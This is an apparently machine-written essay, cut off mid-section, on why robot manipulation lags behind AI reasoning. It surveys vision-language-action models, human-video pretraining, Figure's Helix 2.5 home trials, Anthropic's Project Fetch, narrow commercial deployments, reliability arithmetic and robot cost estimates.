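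Simulators model the same details poorly, so a grasp that a robot practises in simulation can look right and then fail on a real object. Simulation is accurate enough for walking, flying and backflips, and software can score each fall automatically. This helps explain a complaint, which Fortune (2025) reported from a conference, that humanoids can do backflips but many still struggle to grasp a glass of water.

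Another of Goldberg's explanations, that hand motion has more dimensions than language, seems weaker. Language is a one-dimensional string of words from a working vocabulary of about 20,000, while a hand has about 20 independent ways to move, and the number of possible motions grows exponentially with that number. But the number of possible sentences also grows exponentially with their length, and a humanoid robot doing a backflip coordinates about as many joints as a hand has.

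The harm a mistake can do affects how hard a task is to automate, separately from the precision the task requires. Driving allows some error in position, and a car should never touch anything except the road, but driving was still a hard problem because a mistake can kill someone. A warehouse can tolerate dropping 1% of its packages, so robots could start handling objects there before they were reliable enough for surgery.

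The comparison isn't a clean test, because Erdil could reply that wheels and propellers avoid most of what made animal movement difficult. Four-legged robots that climb over rubble weaken that reply but don't refute it.

### Whether the gap will last

If natural selection explains the gap, robots have to compete with learning methods that it refined over hundreds of millions of years. Dexterous trades should then remain unautomated until engineers find comparable methods or give robots much more experience than any person gets. That could take a long time, but Erdil doesn't rule it out, because he accepts that more data can make up for worse algorithms.

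If training conditions explain why AI reasons better than it handles objects, the gap should narrow as companies record more physical contact and find cheaper ways to score it. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), a meta-analysis of 327 papers, found that robot performance improves predictably with data, model size and computing power, as it does for language models. Nobody can yet use these trends to predict how much data a reliable kitchen robot would need.

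The account from training conditions fits more of the evidence, including why walking was automated before handling objects and proofs before legal judgement. People also learn more efficiently than AI in subjects with no evolutionary history, which counts against Erdil's inference that the brain's better methods are confined to old skills. A student can learn advanced mathematics from a few shelves of books, while a language model needs a large part of everything ever written. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* remarks that the human learning algorithm was "designed" for hunting on the savannah but also works for string theory. AI overcame its disadvantage in mathematics with a surplus of text and checkable problems. Evolution may still help to explain why learning to handle objects takes so much data.

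This makes the order less certain than Moravec's paradox suggests. AGI has to do all remote work, including management and negotiation, where feedback is slow and people disagree about what counts as success. Some of that work could be harder to automate than sorting parcels or folding laundry. AI's success in mathematics therefore does not guarantee that AGI will arrive long before useful robots.

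The data shortage could also end abruptly. Amelia Michael, in an essay on how general models could leapfrog current robotics, writes that robot developers have mostly relied on small language models and gained little from each new leading model. But a capable enough model might build simulators that model friction accurately, recover precise movements from existing video, or invent training methods that need less data. Forecasts based on today's methods would then underestimate the pace of progress. Michael also takes seriously the possibility that nothing can replace real-world data, since coding agents hadn't yet dramatically accelerated robotics when she wrote.

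The success rate on XDOF's real robots doubled with a new version of a general model. This favours the faster possibility, although OpenAI may have added robot data to the model's training. Tests by Anthropic suggest that the difficulty now lies in controlling a robot's joints directly. General models mostly failed at this, but they completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained to move the robot.

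## How general models learn to control robots

Anthropic's tests suggest that broad intelligence helps robots but isn't all they need. How much they need depends on the kind of breadth, because a model can be general in its language and reasoning, its visual knowledge, or its physical experience. A robot that puts away shopping uses reasoning to deal with the frozen peas first, visual knowledge to recognise an unfamiliar brand of milk, and physical experience to open a freezer drawer that sticks. AGI, as defined here, needs strong reasoning and a good deal of visual knowledge, but not physical experience, because remote work doesn't involve handling objects. If physical experience matters most, AGI alone won't produce good household robots, and it may be possible to build them before AGI.

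### From web images to motor commands

Google, Figure and Physical Intelligence all build vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model trained on web images and text to caption photographs and answer questions about them. Such a model can identify a pillow but cannot produce the motor commands to lift one.

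The engineers then train it on demonstrations, usually recorded by teleoperation. The model learns to predict the movements from the images and the instruction, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Roboticists call this behaviour cloning. The model learns what the demonstrator did but not why, so it may have no good response in situations that no demonstrator faced.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes a model that controls a robot in two steps. Given camera images and the instruction "clean the bedroom", the model first outputs a smaller instruction, such as "pick up the pillow". It then uses the images and the smaller instruction to compute the next second of movement as 50 successive commands to the robot's joints. The first step can use what the model learned about bedrooms from the web, while the second depends much more on robot data.

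A language model picks words from a fixed list, but a robot's joint can stop at any angle, so π0.5 has a separate part, with 300 million parameters, that produces movements by a method called flow matching. This part starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form a movement like those in the demonstrations.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

A large model can take too long to react, as the charred egg showed. One solution is to have the large model plan while a smaller, faster network controls the movements. *Helix*, Figure's first vision-language-action model for humanoids, works this way. The large model condenses the scene and the instruction into a list of numbers. The smaller network combines that list with its own camera input and sends commands to the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. If a cup starts to slip, the smaller network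 can tighten the grip without waiting for a new plan. It also estimates what percentage of the task is complete, which makes it easier to run several behaviours in sequence.

Google DeepMind uses separate models for planning and movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans tasks lasting several minutes and passes each movement to a vision-language-action model. The second model can control a whole humanoid, including a hand with 22 independent movements that ties knots and seals plastic bags. A smaller version runs on the robot itself, and engineers can typically adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours with fewer than 200 examples. Some physical skill therefore seems to carry over between bodies, though the announcement gives no success rates for the new robots.

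Separating the planner from the controller lets developers improve a robot's planning by using a better general model, but its physical skill still depends on how the controller was trained. The separation also makes it easier to test whether robots need broad intelligence, because experimenters can change one part and keep the other.

### What web knowledge adds

Physical Intelligence used π0.5 to find out which training data helps a robot in an unfamiliar home. Its robots had arms on a mobile base and did chores such as putting dishes in the sink, making a bed and clearing a bedroom floor. About 400 hours of the training data came from robots of the same type. The rest came from stationary robots in many other homes, from older recordings of other types of robot, from people coaching a robot through a task in words, and from web images with captions, questions and labelled objects. The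 company then trained more versions of π0.5, leaving out different sources each time.

The table gives average success rates, first in tests close to the training data and then in tests with kinds of objects that were missing from the robot data. The rates count partial success, so a robot that put away nine of ten dishes would score 90%.

| Training data | Close to the training data | Unfamiliar kinds of objects |
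|---|---|---|
| All sources | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without older data from other types of robot | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

Leaving out web data lowered performance with unfamiliar objects by 20 points and had almost no effect elsewhere. The web data mostly added visual knowledge, since web images let a robot recognise kinds of objects it had never handled. Leaving out data from the stationary robots lowered performance much more in both tests, although those robots could not move around and had different bodies from the one being tested. In these tests, breadth of physical experience mattered more than knowledge from the web.

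The comparison probably understates how much web data contributes. π0.5 is derived from a vision-language model, so even the version "without web data" had already learned from web images and text before the later training from which web data was removed. The experiment also provides little evidence about reasoning, because the instructions were simple and the web data mixed pictures and language together.

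Physical Intelligence also varied the number of different places in the training data. Performance in new homes rose steadily with that number, and after about 100 places it came close to that of a model trained in the test homes themselves. This is encouraging for transfer, since a company can get access to 100 homes. But a model that performs equally well in new and familiar homes may still be unreliable in both. The company, which ran these tests itself, says π0.5 often makes mistakes, both in choosing what to do and in moving.

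### Generalists against specialists

A factory that wants a robot for one job might reasonably ask why it should pay for a general model. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), researchers at the Toyota Research Institute tested whether pretraining on many tasks helps a robot learn a single task. They pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of robot data covering many tasks, then trained it further on one task at a time. They compared it with specialist models trained from scratch on only that task.

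The test was unusually careful for robotics, with about 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. In the real trials, the people running the robots did not know which model they were testing. After extra training, the general model did better overall than the specialists, especially when conditions differed from those in the demonstrations. It also needed only a fifth to a third as much data to learn a new task. Without the extra training, it did not consistently beat the specialists. The researchers attributed this partly to how poorly it followed written instructions.

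The Toyota result supports giving robots broad physical experience, which the general model had and the specialists lacked. It gives much less support to the view that robots need a model with broad knowledge of the world, because the institute's model read its instructions with a fairly small network that was not comparable to a leading language model. The general model's advantage was also limited, since a specialist could still learn the job with enough data. A factory that makes the same part for ten years can collect those extra demonstrations more easily than a household that wants a robot to put away the plates.

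### Learning from people's movements

Each hour of robot data takes an hour of robot time, and usually an operator's time as well. People handle objects all day, and recording them doesn't require a robot. Such recordings could therefore supply far more physical experience, if robots can learn from bodies unlike their own.

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues treated people as one more type of robot. Volunteers did household tasks while wearing a camera on the head and sometimes on each wrist. Software located 17 points on each hand and converted their paths into the kind of movement data a robot produces. The software couldn't reliably tell how far open a hand was, so the model had to learn when to close its gripper from robot data alone.

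The researchers collected only three to five hours of human data for each of their four main tasks. They mixed it in equal parts with robot data for the most similar task and fine-tuned π0.5 on the mixture. Adding the human data raised success at tidying a spice rack in a kitchen new to the robot from 32% to 71%, and success at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The score for clearing a table with unfamiliar objects rose less, from 53% to 63%. In another test, the robot data showed how to put eggs into cartons, but only the human videos showed how to sort them by colour. The robot sorted 57% of eggs correctly when trained without the videos and 78% when trained with them.

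These gains appeared only when the model had already learned from enough varied robot data. Kareer and colleagues compared versions of the model with different amounts of pretraining, and the same human recordings did not help those with little or none. Physical Intelligence, where most of the researchers worked, offers an explanation based on the model's internal features. With little pretraining, the model represents human hands and robot arms separately. As the robot pretraining becomes more varied, the two sets of features begin to overlap, even though the human data stays the same. A model that has seen several kinds of robot arm pick up a jar can apparently treat a human hand as another way to pick it up.

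So physical breadth helps robots directly and also makes a cheaper source of data usable. But a person had recorded the task in the same kitchen where the robot was later tested, so the test was much easier than one in a home that nobody had filmed. The egg test may also understate the value of reasoning. A planner that could give the instruction "put the brown egg in the left carton" might have needed no videos of sorting, because the robot could already place an egg.

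### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

Figure has gone much further with human data. In its *Project Go-Big*, robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms from first-person video of people, with no robot recordings of the task. For its next model, Helix 2.5, the company built Index, a large dataset of human behaviour. In September 2026 it tested the model in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, none of which were in the training data.

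*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), an account on the Korean PyTorch users' forum, describes trials in which a humanoid had to put away 13 to 15 scattered toys, fold towels into a basket, or make a bed. A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the entire task without a person stepping in for safety. The robot had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. An otherwise identical model without the Index pretraining succeeded in 35, or 8%, though Figure itself reports 9%.

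The robot made the bed in 67% of trials and folded the towels in 62%, but put away all the toys in only 40%, partly because missing one toy out of 15 counted as failure. If each toy were an independent attempt, a robot would need about a 94% chance of success per toy to put away all 15 in 40% of trials. Robots that are fairly good at single movements can therefore be poor at whole chores. The scores of Helix 2.5 and π0.5 can't be compared directly because π0.5 got credit for partial success.

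Helix 2.5 is a counterexample to the claim that a robot needs a broadly knowledgeable language model to transfer household skills to new homes. According to the Chinese technology outlet 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Figure pretrained it from random weights on Index alone, whereas the previous model, Helix 02, had started from a vision-language model. Helix 2.5 therefore had no general pretraining on web text and images, and its visual knowledge came from recordings of people doing things. It still did over half of these chores in unfamiliar homes.

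The counterexample is narrow, though. Figure fine-tuned a separate version for each of the three chores on data from other places, and only the homes and objects were new. The robot didn't have to work out what a messy room needed, or stop folding towels because a child had spilled juice. Reasoning could matter a great deal in such situations even if it makes no difference in this test. Figure also didn't report a score for a version that started from a vision-language model in the same homes. The experiment shows that pretraining on human experience is much better than no pretraining, but not whether it is better than pretraining on web knowledge, or whether combining the two would work best.

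There are reasons to take the result seriously even though Figure ran the test itself. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind and that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of the Index dataset, so Figure could not easily have achieved the result by filling the dataset with towel folding. Three days after the announcement, 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reported that rivals said the model doesn't generalise at all. That seems too strong if the homes and objects were as new as Figure says, but rivals could fairly say that the model hasn't been shown to generalise to new chores.

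Kareer and colleagues found that recordings of people helped only after extensive robot pretraining, while Figure pretrained on such recordings alone. The amount of data may explain the difference, since Kareer and colleagues had a few hours per task and Figure had an enormous dataset. The robots' bodies may also matter, because a humanoid with fingers can copy a person more directly than an arm with a two-pronged gripper can.

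Figure also reports that more human data improves its models predictably. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, up to eight times the smallest amount, and their errors in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly. The company used the smaller runs to forecast the largest run's error very closely. But it has not shown that success at tasks in homes, such as making a bed, will rise on the same curve.

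The shortage of physical experience is shrinking without help from AGI. Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, according to 腾讯科技. At that rate, it adds as much as Scale AI's collection in about two days. Matching Goldberg's estimate for text and images would still take about 48 years, but Figure presumably intends to speed up, and a robot may not need as much data as a language model.

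### General models as planners

Google's own evaluations come closest to testing reasoning separately from physical skill. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), a post for developers, explains how to use the model as a planner. A developer lists the robot's abilities as tools, such as "walk to this point" or a vision-language-action model that can grasp objects, and streams live video to the planner. The planner chooses which tool to call, monitors the result, and retries if a step fails. In one demonstration, it used the existing controls of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack on request. The planner can prepare the next step while the robot is still moving, which avoids some of the pauses that slowed GPT-6 Astra.

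Hansen and Xu compared ER 2 with its predecessor, ER 1.6, in three settings. A vision-language-action model carried out the movements on a real robot in the first and in simulation in the second, and a person carried them out by teleoperation in the third. ER 2 did better in all three. The third setting is especially useful because a skilled person makes fewer clumsy movements, so more of the failures come from the planner. A better planner evidently makes a robot more capable even if its controller stays the same. This is the clearest support here for the value of language and reasoning, though some of the gain may have come from ER 2's better understanding of video.

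The planner still tracks physical tasks only roughly. When Google asked it to sort video frames into five bands according to how much of a task was complete, it was right 57.4% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. It did better at finding the moment when something important happened, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second. One of Google's examples is knowing when to stop pouring coffee. Stopping a second late would be enough to overfill a small cup, but the same delay would matter less when a robot is moving from one parcel to the next.

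In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that ER had supervised a newer vision-language-action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines. A humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in the right containers, with a 96% success rate. But 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials or the robot's speed, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the system would work in commercial use.

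### General models as robot engineers

A general model can also help before a robot starts work, by writing the software that connects and controls it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested this with eight of the company's researchers, none of them a robotics expert. They were split into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude, and each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller, then had to connect their own computers to its sensors, write a program to steer it, and make it find and fetch the ball on its own.

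The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot, where online instructions were often wrong. The other team gave up on the easiest method after getting bad advice and needed a hint from the organisers. There were only two small teams, so chance or one good programmer could explain part of the difference. Anthropic also acknowledges that its staff, who use Claude every day, may have been unusually disoriented without it.

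At the time, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone, and it too got stuck at the connection stage. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 in *Project Fetch*. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved commands, but gave no technical help. Four of the tasks had taken the team without Claude 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181. Opus 4.7 did these in an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three attempts, and its programs were about a tenth as long as those of the team with Claude. Anthropic says it made no special effort to improve the model's robotics skills, so the gain came from general progress in AI.

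Claude still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and into position to push it home, but controlled the push badly. People using a handheld controller had managed this after some practice, by watching where the ball rolled and correcting the next push, so the robot was physically capable of it. Neither human team managed to program the robot to do it in the day they had, though a colleague with more robotics experience later did. Ilie and colleagues think current versions of Claude very likely could do so too, given more time and better supporting software.

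Project Fetch shows that reasoning can save a great deal of engineering labour. It shows much less about physical skill, because the robot could already walk. Claude only had to tell it where to go, not train the software that keeps it balanced. In separate simulation tests, Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude could not yet train such software without human help. If general models learn to train it reliably on their own, their reasoning could produce the physical skill that robot companies now get from recordings, and AGI would matter far more to robots than it does as a planner.

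## Robots deployed before general intelligence

Companies that want to sell robots now have to do so before knowing whether general models will learn to train them. They therefore reduce the intelligence a robot needs by controlling its surroundings, restricting it to a narrow task, or keeping a person ready to take over when it gets stuck. Nearly every autonomous robot in commercial use relies on at least one of these methods, but each has drawbacks that limit how widely such robots can be used before AGI.

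### Substitutes for intelligence

*The jagged frontier gets a body* (Asséo, 2026) reports that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total. Factories have controlled their robots' surroundings for decades, and most industrial robots run a fixed program. An arm that welds the same joint on thousands of car frames doesn't need to recognize a car, because the production line brings every frame to the same spot.

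Amazon's Vulcan applies the same idea to a more varied job. It is a fixed robotic arm that picks goods from storage pods and stows them in compartments, at close to human speed. It has to adjust its grip, since a bag of sweets needs gentler handling than a book. But according to Rivière and Denain, Vulcan works in an area closed to people and can move only a short way sideways or up and down, so it doesn't need to find its way around a warehouse or avoid people. In the rare cases where Vulcan can't handle an item, a person does.

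DYNA Robotics chose a narrow task, folding towels. In three months its robot folded more than 200,000 for ten commercial clients, who accepted 99% of them. That is over 2,000 towels a day, with about 20 rejects that a person can refold in a few minutes. In an earlier test, the company's model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Household laundry is less uniform, and Physical Intelligence reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts but 75% with harder items such as jeans. Its robot took about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

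Waymo relies on all three substitutes to some extent. Its cars have one task, though a difficult one, and they drive only in areas the company has mapped in detail and tested, so it expands city by city. It opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020, then moved on to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Its remote staff don't normally steer. When a car needs help getting past a blocked lane, for example, a person can suggest a route for it to drive. One person can therefore help many cars, as long as the cars don't all need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and so many cars sent requests for confirmation that the replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

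1X's NEO depends on people much more heavily, because an operator may have to perform an entire chore through the robot. That is hard to sustain at $499 a month, since an operator who earned $15 an hour and worked one hour a day for each customer would cost about $450 a month, leaving almost nothing for the robot. The arrangement makes sense if 1X needs operators only temporarily, or if it values the recordings they produce. It also lets a stranger see into the customer's home, and Mielnik notes that this has raised doubts about privacy.

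### Humanoids sold and humanoids at work

There seems to be no reliable public figure for how many of 1X's NEO robots had reached homes by the beginning of December 2026. The number of reservations would be a poor guide, because a buyer could reserve one with a deposit of only $200. The sale of NEO is evidence that a company will sell a humanoid before the robot is autonomous, but without a published count, it isn't evidence that such robots are common in homes.

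In the rest of the industry, sales can be a misleading guide to how many robots are working. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) relays an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but at most a few thousand were working. Buyers had acquired most of the others for entertainment. This is one founder's estimate, but the accounts of Agility Robotics, which sells humanoids for warehouses, also suggest that few humanoids are at work. The company listed on the Nasdaq in November at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, with no robot sales, and its flagship customer had three of its robots.

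This counts against using humanoid sales to measure deployment, but not against deployment without AGI in general, since neither Vulcan nor a Waymo car is a humanoid.

### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose a warehouse robot makes 10,000 movements a day, or one every seven seconds over a 20-hour day. If 99% of them succeed, the robot still makes 100 errors a day, compared with 10 if 99.9% succeed. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such robots are over 99% reliable in the warehouses that use them, and possibly 99.9%.

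If a person needs two minutes to fix each error, 100 errors take 3 hours 20 minutes and 10 errors take 20 minutes. In eight hours, that person could handle the errors of two robots at 99% reliability, or 24 at 99.9%. This improvement could decide whether a robot saves money, even though hardly anyone would notice it in a film of the robot working.

Household chores add a different problem because their steps depend on one another. A robot can't load a dishwasher that it has failed to open. Suppose that clearing up after dinner takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and that each has the same chance of success regardless of the others. At 99% per step, the robot finishes the chore about 82% of the time (0.99^20). At 95% per step, it finishes only about 36% of the time. To finish the chore 99% of the time, it would need to succeed at about 99.95% of steps.

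This calculation is too pessimistic for a robot that can notice a failure and try again. Suppose the robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time can try any failed step once more, with the same chance of success. Both attempts at a step will fail only 0.25% of the time, so the whole chore will succeed about 95% of the time instead of 36%. Recovering from mistakes can therefore matter as much as making fewer of them, which is one reason a planner that monitors each step is useful.

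A second attempt doesn't help if the robot broke the glass on the first. It also doesn't help much if the robot failed because it had never seen that kind of dishwasher catch, since it will probably fail the same way again. In a warehouse, engineers can find and remove the cause of a repeated failure, perhaps by taking one awkward product off the robot's list. This is harder in a home, where anything the owner buys can introduce a new cause of failure.

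### Epoch AI's grades

Rivière and Denain tried to measure how capable autonomous robots were by February 2026. They chose 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation that were economically important, used skills useful in other tasks, and had enough demonstrations or deployments to judge. For each task, they took the best robot of any shape and examined its reliability, speed, cost and transfer. They counted only robots that could perceive, decide and act without human control, which excludes welding arms that follow a script and a NEO humanoid controlled by an operator.

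They then gave each task one of five grades:

- **Early research stage:** robots have demonstrated only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots can do most of what the task requires fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, but in a limited area or with a limited role.
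- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

| Grade | Industrial tasks | Household tasks | Navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items | None | Underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | None | None | Delivering food; transporting a person inside a building |
| Validated in lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | None |
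| Significant limits in lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Cleaning a kitchen; watering plants; taking out the trash | None |
| Early research stage | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | None |

No household task had reached even a pilot. In the kitchen, Figure's robot could load a dishwasher with larger items, add detergent and start it, but it had not handled forks or knives. Physical Intelligence's robots could wipe counters and scrub a greasy pan, but no single robot could do the whole job of cleaning a kitchen. A one-armed robot from Loki Robotics carried trash bags out of buildings by elevator, but it took about ten times as long as a person and couldn't close a bag, and operators often had to help with unusual situations. In the closest attempt at furniture assembly, a robot at Berkeley positioned planks while a person screwed them together.

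Rivière and Denain conclude that transfer to new tasks and places is the main bottleneck. In most demonstrations, engineers have fine-tuned the robot for one task in one place. For example, Physical Intelligence's robot could turn a key in a lock, but it oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Hardly anyone would pay for a robot that can open only one door, but one that can pick goods in only one warehouse may be well worth buying.

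Speed matters less. Robots usually take three to ten times as long as people, but a robot that runs for 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does almost seven hours of human work. At home, a slow robot matters little if it does the laundry while people are out.

The grades show what blocks each task, but they are less useful for comparing tasks because they depend on how Rivière and Denain defined them. Their definition of cooking is demanding, since it includes learning new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Tidying a bedroom counts as validated although the robot often failed at its first attempt. The assessment is also ten months old. Figure's trials in 30 homes have since strengthened the evidence of transfer, though its robot still failed too often for people to rely on it.

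### Anthropic's index and the cost of robots

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) appears to contradict Epoch AI's grades. According to 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, it found that robots can already perform 74% of the physical work in American jobs under at least some conditions. Anthropic analysed about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations, taking into account how long each task takes and how many people do the job. Physical tasks made up 46% of working time, so the work robots could perform accounts for 34% of all working hours.

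The two findings seem to conflict mostly because Anthropic's three-quarters includes any task that robots can do "under at least some conditions". Anthropic distinguished tasks that robots can do only in places designed for them, such as an assembly line, from those they can also do in fairly orderly places, such as a warehouse, or even in unpredictable ones, such as a public road. A task that a robot can do only on an assembly line still counts. Rivière and Denain require more, especially that skills transfer to new objects and places. Both findings can be true if robots can do a wide range of physical work, but mostly in settings that people have simplified for them.

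Removing these difficulties costs money. Anthropic found that robots were cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks, though its research page gives that figure as a share of physical tasks. Packing is among the most promising occupations because robots can do 97% of the work. Welding is more typical. A robot with cameras and AI can weld, but a human welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result. Automating all of that would reportedly cost about five times as much as employing the welder. If a company automates only the welding, it still has to pay someone to do the rest of the job.

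Anthropic estimates that if robot prices follow past trends, the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Prices have fallen by about 3% a year, and at that rate a robot would cost about 70% less after 40 years. A 20% price cut, which would take about seven years, would raise the share only to 0.8%. Anthropic also found that each year, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that they previously couldn't. If that continued, it would take about 34 years to halve the quarter of physical work that robots still can't do.

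These forecasts depend on the price trends behind them. If prices fell by 10% a year instead of 3%, the same 70% drop would take about 12 years. A decline that fast is plausible for new types of robot, whose makers have yet to reach large-scale production. Rivière and Denain give prices for humanoids from $13,500 for Unitree's G1 to $130,000 for Figure's. A robot whose skills transferred well to new sites would also need less engineering at each one, which could reduce costs even if the hardware stayed as expensive. But Anthropic notes that capabilities, regulation and people's preferences would still limit the use of cheaper robots.

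The 0.3% probably also understates how much robots have already done, because the index covers tasks in people's present jobs. Robots took over most spot welding in car factories, leaving few people with jobs that consist of it, so little of that work appears in the index. The index is a better measure of how much more work companies would find worthwhile to automate today than of how much they have automated so far.

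### How far narrow robots can spread

Narrow robots can spread furthest where one task employs many people, or where a company can rearrange the workplace around the machine. Driving is a large occupation, and driverless vehicles could take over much of it without any advance in general intelligence if Waymo and its rivals keep adding cities. Mining companies already run thousands of driverless trucks from makers such as Caterpillar and Komatsu in remote areas, with little supervision. Warehouses meet both conditions, because picking and moving goods employs many people and warehouse owners control the shelves, the lighting and who may walk where.

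Factories may have less to gain from better robots. Rivière and Denain report a view that manufacturers have already given specialised manual tasks to machines and the thinking to people, so better robot hands would make only a modest difference. They also report the counterargument that cheaper, more adaptable robots could reach small firms that can't afford a custom assembly line. The counterargument seems right about where the untapped demand is, but it depends on robots being able to apply learned skills to new tasks, because a workshop that makes 50 different parts a month can't pay an engineer to prepare a robot for each one.

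Homes are harder still, although demand is strong. Rivière and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with over 90% reliability would find a large market at around $20,000. A professional cleaner costs an average of $175 a visit in the United States, so a household with a weekly cleaner would recover the price in a little over two years. But the robot would have to do all of the cleaner's work, which a $20,000 machine built for a single chore could not. Asséo expects robots to handle objects on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and provide general help at home in 10 to 15. Even this forecast may be optimistic, because Asséo invests in robotics and helps to sell robots in Europe.

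### Whether deployment supplies the missing data

Supporters of deploying robots first argue that deployment can help solve the problem of transfer. A commercial robot records what it sees and does, and its maker can train the next model on the recordings. That model can do a few more tasks, so the company sells more robots, which record more data. Asséo makes the first step of this argument, writing that each deployment can generate data for the next model. If the cycle works, companies could progress from towels to laundry in general, and eventually to housework, with customers paying for much of the research.

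Models need varied data to learn skills that transfer, but companies make robots deployable by removing variety. A robot that handles two hundred thousand towels learns mainly about towels. Ambi Robotics' recordings of package sorting are similarly narrow, whereas Physical Intelligence's robots benefited from training data from many different homes. A thousand hours of data from a hundred kitchens may therefore be more useful than a hundred thousand hours from one conveyor belt.

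DYNA's robots are the best evidence that a deployed robot's skills can widen gradually. Besides towels and napkins, they have folded shirts of different fabrics and sizes at about 40 an hour, handled garments that were new to them, and worked in an office lobby, a car park and a conference hall. These extend the original skill, but the task is still folding, and the new garments appear to have been of familiar types. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from commercial work and how much from data that DYNA collected deliberately.

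Waymo's history gives less reason to expect that deploying robots will lead to general ability. Years of driving have helped its cars drive in more places, but have not produced a machine that can do other physical tasks, such as unloading luggage. This isn't a fair test of the idea for robots with hands, because the cars' recordings contain almost no handling of objects. It does show that a company can build a large business on one skill and have little reason to broaden it.

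Human takeover should produce more useful data than the other two substitutes. When an operator steps in, the recording shows both a situation that the robot couldn't handle and a way to handle it. NEO's operators could collect such examples in varied homes. Because they would be controlling the robot's own body, engineers wouldn't have to translate human hand movements into robot ones. NEO's dependence on operators may therefore benefit 1X, even though it is a drawback for customers.

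Still, selling unfinished robots is a slow and expensive way to collect varied data. Figure already gathers enormous quantities of human recordings without putting a robot in anyone's home. Deployment has to provide something those recordings lack, most plausibly experience of the robot's own mistakes, such as how a plate slips from its fingers. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would compare a model trained on data from paying customers with one trained on an equal amount of data collected specifically for training. The claim that deployment leads to general physical ability is therefore reasonable but unproven.

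On present evidence, most narrow deployments will improve robots within their niche and in closely related work. Companies that place robots in many different settings and have people correct them have the best chance of building robots that can do a wider range of work. Progress can be measured by how much operator time each new customer requires. If NEO needs less help in its thousandth home than in its tenth, and 1X hasn't restricted the chores, then what it learned in earlier homes is carrying over to new ones. If the help needed per home doesn't fall, 1X will have to hire operators about as fast as it sells robots.

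## Care work as a test of how much intelligence a robot needs

A nursing home already has trained staff who can help a robot that gets stuck, so the robot doesn't need a remote operator as NEO does. But mistakes are more serious than in folding towels, because the robot touches someone who may be frail, frightened or unwilling. Care work is therefore a good test of which parts of a physical job require general intelligence.

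### From bed to bath

Imagine a carer helping an 89-year-old woman with dementia and a painful hip from her bed to the bath. The task has at least five parts, with roughly these demands:

| Part of the task | Strength | Dexterity | General judgement | Human relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting and moving her | High | High | Low | Low |
| Reading pain or refusal | None | Some | High | Some |
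| Judging when to stop | None | Low | High | Some |
| Calling for help | None | None | Low | None |
| Keeping her trust | None | Some | Some | High |

A motorised hoist with a sling can lift her without any intelligence, but getting the sling under her is the hard part. The carer has to roll her onto her good side, slide the cloth beneath her without dragging on thin skin, and notice if an arm is trapped. This would be much harder for a robot that still has trouble with jeans.

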